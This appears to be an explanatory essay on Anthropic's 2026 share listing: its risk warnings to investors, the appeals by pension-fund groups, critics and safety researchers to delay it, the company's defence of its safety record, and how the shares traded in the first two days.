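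Anthropic has warned its investors of the danger, so they can no longer say they were not told. The warnings mainly protect the company from shareholders who might later claim that it hid the danger. They give outsiders no new right to compensation, and a general warning would not normally prove that a shareholder knew about a specific wrong.

Anthropic also warns investors that its position on safety could cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company expects its views might bring more scrutiny or harsher regulation. A shareholder who later objected to the cost of caution would have had some notice, but the warning is not a promise to be cautious. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety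 promises as profits loom*).

### The SOC letter and other appeals to investors

On 10 November, SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, wrote to prospective investors urging caution about Anthropic's IPO. It had already asked Anthropic to wait, citing safety concerns, as Investing.com reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It also asked Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the banks selling the shares, to postpone. The banks were a sensible target because they could have delayed the whole sale, which no single buyer could do.

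Other critics wanted the government to step in. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, argued that ordinary savers would bear the losses if Anthropic could not meet nearly $900 billion of spending commitments. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted greater scrutiny before the risks entered the public markets. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump who usually opposes slowing AI down, said the IPO should wait until someone investigated the claims of a researcher who had resigned over safety. These critics disagree about AI policy, and some were more worried about savers' money than about harm from the technology.

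The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes signed it, as did people who want AI to advance faster. They accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The campaigner Max Tegmark made a similar charge directly to prospective investors. Mowshowitz finds some support for it in the filing, where, on his reading, Anthropic presents self-improving AI as central to its business and says it would lose to rivals without it.

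Anthropic responds that a careful leading company can improve the behaviour of the whole industry. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants AI developers to compete on safety and has stayed true to that aim. Its supporters can point to the trust, the tests before each release and its stated willingness to delay or withhold models. On the morning of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not yield to business or political pressure. The February decision is easier to defend if a pause by Anthropic alone would let less careful developers overtake it.

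That defence depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which an outside shareholder has few ways to check. Amodei's promise is also broader than the filing. According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes most of Anthropic's plans to slow down conditional on the rest of the industry joining in. The filing is the better guide to what shareholders can expect, because securities law penalises false statements in it, while a speech at the opening bell sets no standard that Anthropic could fail to meet.

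The appeals did not stop the sale. The banks used their whole option to buy extra shares. The price opened at $111.50 on the first day, a third above what the first buyers had paid, and fell to $88.91 by the end of the second day. Some pension funds may have stayed out because of SOC's letter, but other buyers more than made up for them.
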